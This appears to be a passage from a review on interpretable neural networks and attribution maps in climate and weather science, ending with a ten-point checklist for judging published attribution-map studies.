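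In 2022, Barnes and colleagues built an interpretable neural network that classifies a map by how similar its parts are to a small set of prototypes, which are parts of training maps at particular locations. They used it to identify the state of the Madden-Julian oscillation. A reader can trace each classification to specific past dates with similar conditions in the same place. In 2025, Horinouchi and colleagues built a simpler model to forecast whether a tropical cyclone will intensify rapidly. According to Higgs and colleagues, it counts how many of twelve quantities fall within favourable ranges, so a forecaster can see what each one contributes.

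How much skill an interpretable model loses depends on the task. Linear methods performed much worse than the networks on the artificial sea surface temperatures and on daily rainfall, but Barnes and colleagues reported only a small loss of accuracy for their prototype network. Rudin disputes that a trade-off is inevitable, especially when the inputs are a few meaningful quantities. The ocean regimes of Clare and colleagues, with eight inputs per grid point, would be a good test of her view, since a small decision tree could be trained on the same inputs and its accuracy compared with the network's.

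Some models are also easier to read than others. The prototype network still uses convolutional layers to calculate similarity, so a reader can see which past map the network matched to the input but not always which feature made the two similar. Higgs and colleagues doubt that scoring schemes like the one for cyclones can handle many inputs with complex interactions.

More importantly, reading a model can only establish claims about the model itself. The network f = 2s in the sea level example is a regression with a single coefficient, as easy to read as a model can be, but a scientist could still wrongly conclude from it that sea level causes El Niño.

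O'Loughlin and colleagues proposed another standard in 2025, based on the history of physical climate models. Those models are also too complex for anyone to grasp as a whole, but researchers can often trace an error to one part, such as the formulas for clouds, and fix it. O'Loughlin and colleagues call this component-level understanding. They distinguish it from knowing that a model passes a test and from knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs. Attribution maps provide only the second kind of knowledge. They recommend building AI models with parts that researchers can understand separately.

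Tian and colleagues came close to such a diagnosis with NeuralGCM, a hybrid weather model that calculates the large-scale flow from physical equations and uses neural networks for processes such as clouds and radiation. Its sensitivities had sensible upstream patterns but were noisy at some heights. They attribute the good patterns to the physical part and the noise to the networks, so developers could start by examining the networks. The same reasoning is hardly possible with GraphCast, which has no separate part for clouds.

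A purely data-driven network may still contain parts with a physical meaning. Higgs and colleagues describe an experiment by Fear and colleagues, who took a transformer trained on physics simulations and compared its internal values for flows with and without a feature such as a vortex. Adding the difference to the internal values while the network was running made vortices appear, and subtracting it suppressed them. The same differences also worked for other physical systems. An attribution map cannot replace this kind of intervention on the network's own parts, but nobody has yet shown that it works in a full weather or climate model.

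### A checklist for a published attribution map

1. Identify which claim the study makes. "The network relies on the North Atlantic" needs less evidence than "the North Atlantic drives the change".
2. Look for the output target, the baseline, the scaling and any LRP rules. Without them, the map can't be matched to a question.
3. Check the network's skill on observations, or on a climate model that it wasn't trained on, and compare it with a simple method. If regression does as well, its coefficients are easier to interpret.
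4. Ask whether the highlighted inputs were changed in a realistic way, and whether the output changed by the expected amount.
5. See whether the map survives retraining from different starting weights. Several attribution methods applied to one network don't answer this.
6. Find out how the examples were chosen. One striking map may come from thousands, and an average may cover only the correct predictions.
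7. Compare the map with a plain average of past events or a signal-to-noise map. The network adds something only where the maps differ or where it does better in a further test.
8. Check whether the physical explanation came before the map. A mechanism proposed afterwards needs a test on other data.
9. If the study compares sensitivities with a physical model, look for a number as well as similar pictures, and check which processes the physical model leaves out.
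10. If the study claims a cause, find the experiment that changed it. Note what else changed at the same time, and whether the experiment took place in a simplified model, a full climate model or the real world.
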